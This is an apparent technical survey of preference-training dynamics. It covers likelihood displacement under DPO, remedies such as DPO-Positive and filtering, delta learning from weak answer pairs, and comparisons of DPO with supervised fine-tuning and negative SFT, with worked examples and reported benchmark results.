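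The rejected answer loses only 0.0005, but the favourite gains 0.046, nearly all of it from two answers that the step did not target. A rare answer has almost no probability to lose, but the gradient of its log-probability is still close to full size, so the step still changes the other logits. For a small step, an answer gains only if its probability exceeds $\sum_{k \neq r} p_k^2 - p_r(1-p_r)$, where $r$ is the rejected answer. Here that threshold is 0.444, and only the favourite exceeds it. In the earlier three-answer example, the threshold was 0.08, so both of the other answers gained.

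This calculation is not specific to language. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) produces a similar redistribution in multiclass logistic regression, a simple classifier, by applying negative updates to low-probability classes.

The cancellation between DPO's two terms, which protected the third answer in that example, breaks down in longer answers. Once the chosen and rejected answers diverge, the rejected tokens appear in contexts that the chosen answer never reaches, and there the unlikelihood term acts alone. The network's shared parameters then carry the change elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland's formula for the effect of training on a prompt $x$ and answer $y$ on the predictions for another prompt $x'$ is, to first order,

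$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $G$, $K$ and $A$ are the prediction gap, similarity and normalization from Ren's thesis. The formula covers a single prediction. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study over-refusal, but applies it only to the first token of an answer because whole sequences are more complicated.

The evidence for longer answers is therefore experimental. Ren tracked several kinds of answers and found that most lost probability much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate. Even the chosen answer became less likely, while the outputs that were already most likely gained probability. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* calls this effect squeezing and uses it to explain why long DPO runs on off-policy data make even the desired answers less likely.

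DPO's shrinking weight should limit the damage, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it shrinks slowly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to this slow decline. The loss on easy pairs is already small, but the weight often remains large enough for the rejected answer's gradient to destabilize training.

### Does the effect last through training?

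Ren and Sutherland's account describes one update at a time. Wang and colleagues object that an update's push towards outputs the model already finds likely may not last, since the model changes and the positive updates interfere. Their DPO measurements, described earlier, use a method called endpoint probing. The endpoints are the trained model's answers to held-out prompts. At each earlier checkpoint, they compute the gradients of the SFT loss on the endpoints and of the training loss. The score is the inner product of the two gradients.

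A positive score means that a small step on the training loss would make the final answers more probable. Because gradients add, the score is exactly the sum of a part from the likelihood term and a part from the unlikelihood term. For example, if a two-parameter model has an endpoint gradient of (1, 2), a likelihood gradient of (3, 1) and an unlikelihood gradient of (−2, −0.5), the two parts are 5 and −3, and the full loss has a score of 2.

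The inner product is a first-order estimate, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate. Wang and colleagues compared it with the actual change after one gradient step, for DPO on Qwen3-1.7B and PPO on Pythia-2.8B, and found an almost perfect correlation. The training runs used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients, so the inner product describes the effect of the loss gradient rather than that of the exact step taken.

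They first examined negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains only on unwanted answers and is mainly used to make models forget material. Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters unlearned 200 examples from TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious facts. For preference training, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B went through SFT and then DPO or PPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Three other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on function calling, simulated retail service and mathematics. GRPO samples several answers per prompt, then raises the probability of those with rewards above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. The table shows which way each half of the loss moved the model relative to its final answers.

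| Training | Updates that raise answers | Updates that lower answers | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | none | towards | towards |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | towards | no clear effect | towards |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset, early | towards | away | towards |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset, late | away | towards | towards |
| PPO, prompts from another dataset | towards | away | near zero, slightly away |
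| GRPO, held-out prompts | towards | away | fluctuates, but towards on mathematics |

The NPO result fits Ren and Sutherland's account, although a loss with a single component would be expected to move a model towards its own final answers for most of training. Even with NPO, the two gradients became less aligned as training went on. In PPO and GRPO, the negative half consistently opposed the final answers. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sustaining exploration of alternative answers. Their measurements are consistent with that interpretation, but they did not test whether the exploration finds better answers.

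Drawing training answers from the model itself does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also ran DPO on fresh pairs sampled from the current model, and the two halves still switched roles, as in ordinary DPO. But in on-policy distillation, where a student trains on its own answers using a stronger model's probabilities as the signal, the negative half moved towards the final answers at every checkpoint. Both results come from single runs.

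A component with a negative score can still be useful. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the half of DPO whose score was negative. In one experiment they trained with only the positive half early in DPO, and in another they continued a DPO run with only the negative half late in training. Win rates fell in both cases, so the removed updates were useful. They suggest that the two halves regularize each other, with each keeping the other from going too far.

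The ablations don't establish that mechanism. The trainers removed one half of the loss without rescaling the other, so they changed the loss's total strength as well as its composition. They also did not remove either half while its score was positive. Doing so would show whether the score predicts how much a component matters. GPT-5.5 judged the answers against the SFT model's on AlpacaEval without the length correction, so changes in answer length may account for part of the fall.

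### When the chosen answer falls too

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement benign if the probability lost by the chosen answer goes to answers about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment uses prompts that ask the model to say in one word whether it agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of words. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

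| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | No, Never, Maybe, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | spelling variants of "yes" |

The last row shows a large but harmless displacement. In the other three rows, the chosen and rejected words mean nearly the same thing, and much of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

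A DPO step can lower the probability of the chosen answer along with the rejected one, because all tokens' logits depend on the same hidden vector. A language model computes this vector for the current context, and each token's logit is its inner product with the token's own output vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose one coordinate of these vectors measures how affirmative a word is, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training to prefer "No" over "Never" makes the hidden vector more affirmative. A step of size 1 changes the logits by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". If the three words start at probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they end at 0.03, 0.68 and 0.29. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, which lowers the loss, but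 "Yes" has gained the probability that both words lost.

*MaPPO* (2025) summarizes a different explanation, which Rafailov and co-authors proposed after their original DPO paper. As *MaPPO* describes it, the average log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. This argument works if the chosen answers are typical samples from the reference model, which is roughly the aim of running SFT on them first. Any change to the model then lowers their average log-probability, whether or not the change is bad. This probably accounts for some benign displacement, but it can't be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped the SFT stage.

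For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden vectors along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A high score means that lowering the rejected answer's probability is likely to lower the chosen answer's too. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable, so they tested the score in ordinary training. They trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, and ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost it in the highest-scoring ones. The unnormalized score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, so it partly reflects length.

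### Entangled gradients

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "gradient entanglement" for the way each answer's change in probability depends on the other answer's gradient. As explained earlier, the chosen answer loses probability if the overlap $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$. By the same reasoning, the rejected answer gains probability if the overlap exceeds $\lVert g_r \rVert^2$, and the margin grows in both cases.

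Suppose the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, $g_c$ and $g_r$, satisfy $\lVert g_c \rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_r \rVert^2 = 9$ and $g_c \cdot g_r = 5$. In units of the step size times the weight, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4, so both answers become less probable while the margin grows by 3. Yuan and colleagues often observed this pattern because the rejected gradient tended to be larger. If the sizes were reversed, both answers would become more probable, which matters if training is meant to stop the model from giving the rejected answer.

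In their theory, the problem comes from the tokens that both answers share. If two answers differ by one word in the middle, the tokens before it cancel, and the chosen token gains probability at the differing word. The tokens after it are the same in both answers, but their contexts differ slightly. The unlikelihood term lowers their probability after the wrong word, which also lowers it after the right word. The drop is larger when the shared ending is longer.

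Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. With the single-word answers "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer gained probability. Adding "sentiment" to both answers made the chosen one lose probability, and adding "sentiment based on my judgement" made it lose more. However, the gradients in both of these cases still met the condition for an increase. Yuan and colleagues think the one-step approximation may be too loose, so the inequality explains the general tendency better than it predicts individual runs.

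The single-word result seems to conflict with the "No" and "Never" experiment, where the answers also had one token each, but the two theorems make different assumptions about which parts of the model change. Yuan and colleagues freeze the hidden vectors and train only the output layer, assuming that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. The two gradients then have a negative inner product, and the chosen token's probability always rises. Razin and colleagues let the hidden vector change, so the probabilities of two words with similar meanings can both fall.

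Researchers also disagree about how to recognize pairs that risk lowering the chosen answer's probability. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) found that this probability fell when the two answers differed by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict such drops in UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. Both findings can be true if a small edit distance is one way for answers to be similar inside the network, and if few UltraFeedback pairs are near-copies.

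### Remedies and what they change

We can compare the remedies using the invented gradients from the last example. With weights $d_c$ on the chosen answer and $d_r$ on the rejected one, the chosen answer gains probability if $4d_c > 5d_r$, and the rejected answer loses probability if $5d_c < 9d_r$. Both happen only when $d_c/d_r$ is between 1.25 and 1.8. DPO fixes the ratio at 1, so in this example both answers lose probability.

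An added SFT term raises only $d_c$. At the start of training, the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ give a ratio of 21. In this example, the chosen answer's log-probability then rises by 3.95 per unit of learning rate, but the rejected answer's rises by 4.80. A value of $\alpha$ between 0.0125 and 0.04 would raise the chosen answer and lower the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues found that losses with an explicit term for the chosen answer consistently raised its log-probability on TL;DR, a dataset of forum-post summaries. The increase is weak evidence of better preference learning, since the term can raise the rejected answer's log-probability too.

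DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, applies a penalty only while the chosen answer is less probable than under the reference model. In Yuan and colleagues' notation it replaces $\beta m$ inside the logistic function with

$$\beta m - \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right)$$

When the chosen answer's probability is above its reference level, DPO-Positive has the same gradient as DPO. Below that level, the ratio $d_c/d_r$ rises from 1 to $1 + \lambda/\beta$. In the first section's example, DPO's loss fell from 0.69 to 0.31 even though both answers lost probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty cancels all of that improvement. In Yuan and colleagues' runs on TL;DR, DPO-Positive raised the probability of the chosen answers, while plain DPO lowered it. The penalty prevents the chosen answer's probability from falling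 but does not control which other answers become more likely.

Filtering removes the pairs with the largest overlap and leaves the loss unchanged. Razin and colleagues tested it on a safety task where DPO had cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on unsafe training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. A dataset with clearly different answers, collected from a range of models, avoided the problem without filtering. That is probably the better option when a developer can choose the data, since filtering discards at least 85% of the pairs.

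Yuan and colleagues also suggest dividing each gradient by its length. This sets $d_c/d_r$ to $\lVert g_r \rVert / \lVert g_c \rVert$, which is 1.5 in the example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a small step then does not lower the probability of the chosen answer or raise that of the rejected one. They present this as a potential design, and it requires computing the two gradients separately for every pair.

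Other remedies weaken the unlikelihood term. NPO multiplies it by $2\sigma\big(\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$, which approaches zero as the unwanted answer becomes rarer. The decline is slow at $\beta = 0.1$, where an answer that has lost 10 in log-probability still gets 54% of the initial weight. *MaPPO* uses prior knowledge about the answers to soften the push on the rejected one and reports markedly less squeezing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the update only after the rejected answer has become very improbable, on the grounds that many rejected answers are still informative before then. This targets the case where a negative step lowers the rejected answer's probability only slightly and affects the other answers most. It may also produce a smaller margin than DPO without making the rejected answer much more likely, so the margin is a poor way to compare the two.

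Among the 2026 remedies, the strongest results come from Wang and colleagues' controlled DPO, which changes the weights of both loss terms during training instead of simply weakening the negative one. The weight on the likelihood term falls from twice its normal value to zero, while the weight on the unlikelihood term rises from zero to twice its normal value. On Qwen3-1.7B, models trained with several such schedules won 83.6% to 87.9% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 72.1% for standard DPO. On Llama3-8B, they won 69.5% to 77.5%, against 67.1%. These win rates are again not corrected for length.

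The schedule chosen for Qwen3-1.7B trains on only the likelihood half for the first 100 steps and only the unlikelihood half after step 200. It omits nearly the same updates whose removal lowered win rates in the ablations. The main differences are the doubled weights and the gradual transition between the halves, so win rates in the ablations may have fallen because of how the trainers removed the updates rather than because the updates were missing.

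## On the same preference pairs, does DPO beat supervised fine-tuning?

DPO usually beats supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same pairs when the chosen answers are no better than what the model already writes. In that case, SFT makes the model worse, while DPO preserves or improves it. SFT can do better when the chosen answers come from a much stronger model, or when the model's probabilities need to match how often it is right.

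### Pairs written by weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built a preference dataset from the answers of models weaker than the ones they wanted to improve. They started from UltraFeedback and removed every answer from a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100. The strongest remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091, below the two models they trained, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (1103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1176). They trained each model with DPO on the pairs and, separately, with SFT on the chosen answers. The table gives the 8B model's scores on eight benchmarks.

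| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.0 | 34.6 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 78.2 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
| BigBenchHard (general reasoning) | 72.7 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.1 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
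| HumanEval+ (coding) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Average | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO finished 8.4 points ahead of SFT, mostly because SFT lowered the starting model's score by 7.8 points. DPO raised it by only 0.6. More than half of the drop from SFT came on IFEval and AlpacaEval, where the model learned to follow instructions the way older models did. On coding, DPO did slightly worse than SFT. The 3B model showed the same pattern, averaging 57.8 before training, 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

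How much SFT lowers the score depends on training settings such as the learning rate, and a small enough learning rate would leave the model close to its starting score of 63.9. The result is therefore better evidence that the model had nothing useful to learn from these answers through SFT than that SFT always lowers the score by eight points.

Some of the chosen answers may also have been better than Llama's own, rather than "weaker", because UltraFeedback's chosen answer is the best-rated of several and can be better than the average answer from the model that wrote it. Two further experiments rule out this possibility.

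### Bold headings and the model's own answers

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average when the prompt asked for bold sections. The researchers then generated answers with exactly two, three or nine headings and trained on 16,384 examples.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
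|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the model's heading count because the model had started at 5.9. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the count to 81.1, although no training answer had more than three. DPO on pairs with equal counts barely changed the count, and DPO on reversed pairs lowered it, so the increase came from preferring the answer with more headings, not from DPO itself.

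The result also shows that training can take formatting too far. In one published example, the trained model puts nearly every word in bold, which no reader would want. DPO's loss doesn't specify how many headings are enough. SFT on examples with nine headings also produced more headings than the examples had, which simple imitation does not explain.

The second experiment used general quality instead of a style feature. Geng and colleagues sampled 50,000 prompts and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each one by always picking the most probable next token. They trained the same model with these as the chosen answers and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's as the rejected ones, so the chosen answers were no better than what the model already produced. The model averaged 63.9 before this training. SFT on the model's own answers lowered the average to 62.7, possibly through overfitting. DPO raised it to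 64.3, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2.

These effects are small. DPO improved seven of the eight benchmarks, but about half of the average gain came from IFEval. The reversed pairs are the most useful part of the experiment because they change only the labels and keep the loss, prompts and answers fixed. The labels made a difference of 1.1 points.

### Why a difference can teach more than an example

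SFT's loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers, including their mistakes. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can move the model toward better answers even when both answers in the pair are poor.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. Each input is a random point in high-dimensional space, and its true label depends on which side of a plane it falls. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the true one: 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%. Suppose a student with 80% accuracy learns from two teachers with 70% and 60%. SFT on the better teacher's labels, run to convergence, aligns the student's vector with that teacher's, so the student's accuracy drops to 70%.

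Preference training raises the better teacher's label and lowers the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two gradients cancel and the student learns nothing, just as DPO ignores the shared opening words of two answers. Where they disagree, the update points towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, the update is proportional to

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

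where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the arrows of the better and worse teacher. Because the better teacher points more nearly in the true direction, $v$ always has a positive component along it. Training helps at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e > 0$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the teachers and the student make with the true arrow. The quantity $e$ measures how far $v$ points along the student's existing error. In the example, the first term is 0.279 × 0.345, or about 0.096, so training helps unless the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular, so $e$ is close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, the proof guarantees that at least 90% of random teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve the student.

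The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all three models' errors are perpendicular, the student in this example peaks at 80.2%. Adding all of $v$ to a student arrow of length 1 lowers the student to 71%. If the two teachers make the same kind of error and the worse one makes more of it, most of the error cancels in the subtraction, and the student peaks at 87.4%. Two models of different sizes from the same family may well share many of their errors, which would make them a better pair than the theorem requires.

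The theorem leaves out DPO's shrinking weight and uses the plain difference of log-probabilities as its loss. Rafailov and colleagues found that this loss produced meaningless text in language models, and the proof holds only for a limited number of steps. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the difference gives the right direction for training, but it doesn't show how far a real model should move in that direction.

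### Replacing strong answers with weak pairs

A half-point gain would matter little in practice, but the same idea gave much larger gains on a model that had gone through SFT and not yet preference training. Tülu 3 is a family of Llama-based models with a published training recipe. Its preference data cover 271,000 prompts, with answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters judged by GPT-4o. The judging alone cost about $10,000.

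Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and removed the strong models. A small model wrote every chosen answer, the next smaller model in its family wrote the rejected one, and no judge evaluated either answer. The starting model averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data for DPO | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Trained model's average |
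|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several stronger models | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset matched the original while using about 6% of the computation for generating answers. Its lead of 0.4 should not count as a win, because differences of this size can come from the random seed. Geng and colleagues report the best of five seeds for their setup, as the Tülu 3 developers also picked the best of several runs.

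The teachers are also weaker than the student only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's 31.2, and it also does better on MMLU and TruthfulQA. In those areas, its chosen answers were strong examples that SFT could also have used. Benchmarks where the teacher is worse than the student give cleaner evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2 on GSM8K against the student's 76.0, yet training on its pairs raised the student to 79.8. With the best dataset, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, which is more than a third of that dataset's total gain. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, training on each of the four datasets lowered the score by between 1.5 and 2.5 points.

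The recipe also raised the average of a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when that model was trained on its original preference data. It worked with SimPO in place of DPO too, although the gain was a point smaller. Both starting models had already learned from strong answers during SFT, so the experiments show that the preference stage can work without strong supervision but don't show this for the whole pipeline.

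The Allen Institute for AI has since used the delta-learning findings to design contrastive pairs for its own models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained with SFT, then DPO on these pairs, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The reasoning models improved at every stage. According to Ettinger and colleagues, DPO extends the models' reasoning beyond what SFT alone provides and prepares them for reinforcement learning. For the models that answer without long reasoning, they added pairs that favour concise answers and pairs from longer conversations.

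A gain at each stage is weaker evidence than a matched comparison because each stage changes both the data and the loss. Ettinger and colleagues describe their contrastive data as high-quality, so the Olmo 3 results don't show whether pairs of weak answers would be enough in a full-scale pipeline.

### How good must the chosen answers be?

Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the chosen answers' quality from the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. They used seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and paired each with every smaller one, taking the larger model's answers as chosen. This gave 21 datasets over the same 100,000 prompts. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset with DPO and, for comparison, ran SFT on the chosen answers alone.

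SFT improved the student only when the answers came from a model that was better on average, and stronger models gave larger gains. DPO helped even when the chosen answers came from the 1.5B model, which is far weaker than the student, though the gain was smaller. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, making them better added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model gave a larger gain than SFT on answers from the 72B model.

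Two features of the experiment favour DPO. Geng and colleagues plotted the best DPO result for each model that wrote chosen answers, which for the 72B model meant the best of six datasets, while SFT had only one. The student had also already gone through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o, so, as they acknowledge, it may have had little left to gain from more SFT. A student fresh from pretraining might benefit much more from SFT on the 72B model's answers.

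The experiments suggest that the chosen answers used for DPO should not be much worse than the model's own, and that above this rough threshold their absolute quality matters less. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average in the best weak dataset and 4.44 in the original Tülu 3 data, yet the two datasets produced models that performed nearly equally well.

### How large and clean must the gap be?

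The quality gap predicted DPO's results better. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each Qwen model, and the trained student's average score rose with the gap between the two models' ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. The cheaper Qwen pairs probably matched it because both datasets had gaps large enough to be on the flat part of the curve.

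Labelling pairs by model size assumes that the larger model's answer is always better, which is sometimes false. When GPT-4o relabelled the best weak dataset, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. Most of the difference was on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o's labels made the student's answers about 200 characters longer, and the benchmark's length correction probably penalized that.

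So disputed labels, about one in five, did no visible harm as long as the chosen answers were better on average. The logistic-regression proof predicts this, since it also averages over wrong labels. Earlier work that Geng and colleagues cite goes further, using pairs in which both answers are wrong but one is closer to the truth. Training on those pairs also gave gains on tasks such as writing biographies.

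The kinds of differences behind the rating gap matter as well as its size. In some of the pairs that Geng and colleagues inspected, only the 3B model solved a mathematics problem. In others, it gave more detail or worked through a question that the 1.5B model answered without explanation. The rejected answers were also longer, averaging 777 tokens against 709 for the chosen ones. When Qwen 1.5B was preferred over 0.5B, the rejected answers averaged 1,318 tokens and the chosen ones 777, apparently because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. Some of the rating gap therefore reflects failures that an 8B model rarely makes and may gain little from avoiding.

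The model that is better overall can also be worse at a particular skill. Qwen 2.5 3B beats the 1.5B model on most benchmarks but is easier to talk into harmful answers, and the student trained to prefer its responses became easier to manipulate too.

### Cases where SFT does as well or better

SFT beat DPO within the same set of Qwen experiments. When the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, DPO made the student worse, while SFT on the 72B answers improved it. These were the only two of the 21 datasets on which DPO made the student worse, and the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training.

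Geng and colleagues suspect the unlikelihood term is the cause. If the rejected answer is much better than anything the student writes, training against it discourages good behaviour. Similarity between the answers may also contribute, since large models from one family may write answers close enough to cause likelihood displacement. Either way, a developer who has very strong answers but no clearly worse ones to pair with them has a reason to prefer SFT.

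*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a second example of SFT working when its examples are good enough. The paper tests whether a model that follows an instruction also follows close variants of it, such as the same request with a different word limit. Its benchmark has 541 groups of ten related prompts, and a model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on single prompts but 78.4% on groups.

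Dong and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for 312 steps with two datasets. General instruction data from Alpaca, an older open dataset, slightly lowered the group score. The second dataset raised it steadily to more than 45%, using prompts close to the benchmark's and answers that were written by a much stronger model and passed a check. This difference is consistent with the Qwen results, since only the second dataset contained answers better than the model's own. The gain probably overstates how well the skill transfers, because the training and test prompts came from the same 541 original prompts and the filter removed only exact matches.

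The third case is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same data from seven tasks. For classification, they measured confidence from the probabilities of the possible labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

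SFT reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, and the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues argue that SFT fits the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data, whereas DPO fits only the change relative to the reference model.

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 70% of the time, and 70% of its answers in the training data are labeled "Yes, correct" and the rest "No". The average SFT loss is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "Yes", and it is lowest at $p = 0.7$. For DPO, "Yes" is the chosen word in 70% of the pairs and "No" in the rest. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.7$, which means a margin $m$ of $0.85/\beta$.

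With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 8.5, so a model that started at 50% ends up giving "Yes" a probability of 99.98%. With $\beta = 1$ it ends at exactly 70%, but only because it started at 50%. A model that started at the correct 70% would move to 84%, because DPO adds the evidence in the pairs to the reference model's log-odds. This dependence on the starting point lets DPO improve a model with weak answers, but it also makes the resulting probabilities poor estimates of accuracy.

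Xie and colleagues propose running SFT after reinforcement learning, using the model's own correct answers as targets on the open-ended tasks. Qwen3-4B had already gone through GRPO before their experiments, so its improved calibration is evidence that a late SFT stage can repair the damage from reinforcement learning.

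## Can supervised fine-tuning close the gap by using negative examples, labels or feedback?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has matched or beaten preference optimization in several experiments when its training data included information about mistakes. That information usually came from an outside source, such as GPT-4, reference answers or a reward model, so the methods differed in how much information they received as well as in their losses. The strongest evidence for negative examples comes from models that describe images. The main tests of quality labels date from 2023 and compare SFT with PPO, and few experiments directly compare SFT on written feedback with DPO.

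### Turning mistakes into new questions

Negative supervised fine-tuning (nSFT) keeps the ordinary SFT loss and turns the mistakes in a rejected answer into new training examples. The method comes from *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, which studies models that answer questions about images. The procedure for each image has four steps:

1. The model describes the image, and its description serves as the rejected answer.
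2. GPT-4 compares the description with a reference caption, using a checklist of possible errors. The checklist covers single objects (identity, colour, number, actions) and the whole scene (positions, background, events).
3. GPT-4 writes five questions and answers that correct the errors it found.
4. Ordinary SFT trains the model on the reference caption and the new conversation.

For book covers, nSFT generated the new data with a simple template instead of GPT-4. If the model had mistaken a travel book for a recipe book, the new data included the question "Is this a travel book?" with the answer "Yes" and "Is this a recipe book?" with the answer "No".

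This loss does not directly lower the probability of the bad description. Training on "No" after the recipe question directly lowers the probability of "Yes" only in that context, so the model's free descriptions improve only if the change carries over through shared parameters. But this loss lets the developer choose which answer gains probability, which an unlikelihood term does not.

The argument for nSFT relies on splitting DPO's gradient into two SFT steps, but the paper gives both steps the coefficient $1/m$, where $m$ is the margin, instead of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The error comes from the derivation in the appendix, which differentiates $-\log(\beta m)$ instead of $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 4, the printed coefficient is 0.25 instead of 0.040. At the start of training, the margin is zero and the printed coefficient is infinite. With a negative margin,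 it would push the model towards the rejected answer. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because nSFT's loss doesn't contain this coefficient.

### How nSFT compares with DPO

The main experiment started from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, and used 10,000 examples from LLaVA-150k, a dataset with long image captions. It compared nSFT with continued SFT on the reference captions and with three forms of DPO. GT-DPO uses the reference caption as the preferred answer and the model's own description as the rejected one. SeVa uses a noised output of the model as the rejected answer, and SIMA builds its pairs from the model's own answers. Each number in the table is the sum of the improvements on a group of benchmarks.

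| Method | Question answering | Comprehension | Avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT | −1.8 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| GT-DPO | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| SeVa | +0.1 | +2.4 | +5.8 |
| SIMA | +1.5 | +2.2 | +9.6 |
| nSFT | +2.3 | +4.6 | +11.8 |

The comprehension totals match the sum of only two of that group's three benchmarks. The third, MME, has a much larger scale. nSFT also scored highest on MME, with 1550 points, compared with 1490 to 1511 for the DPO methods and 1510 before training.

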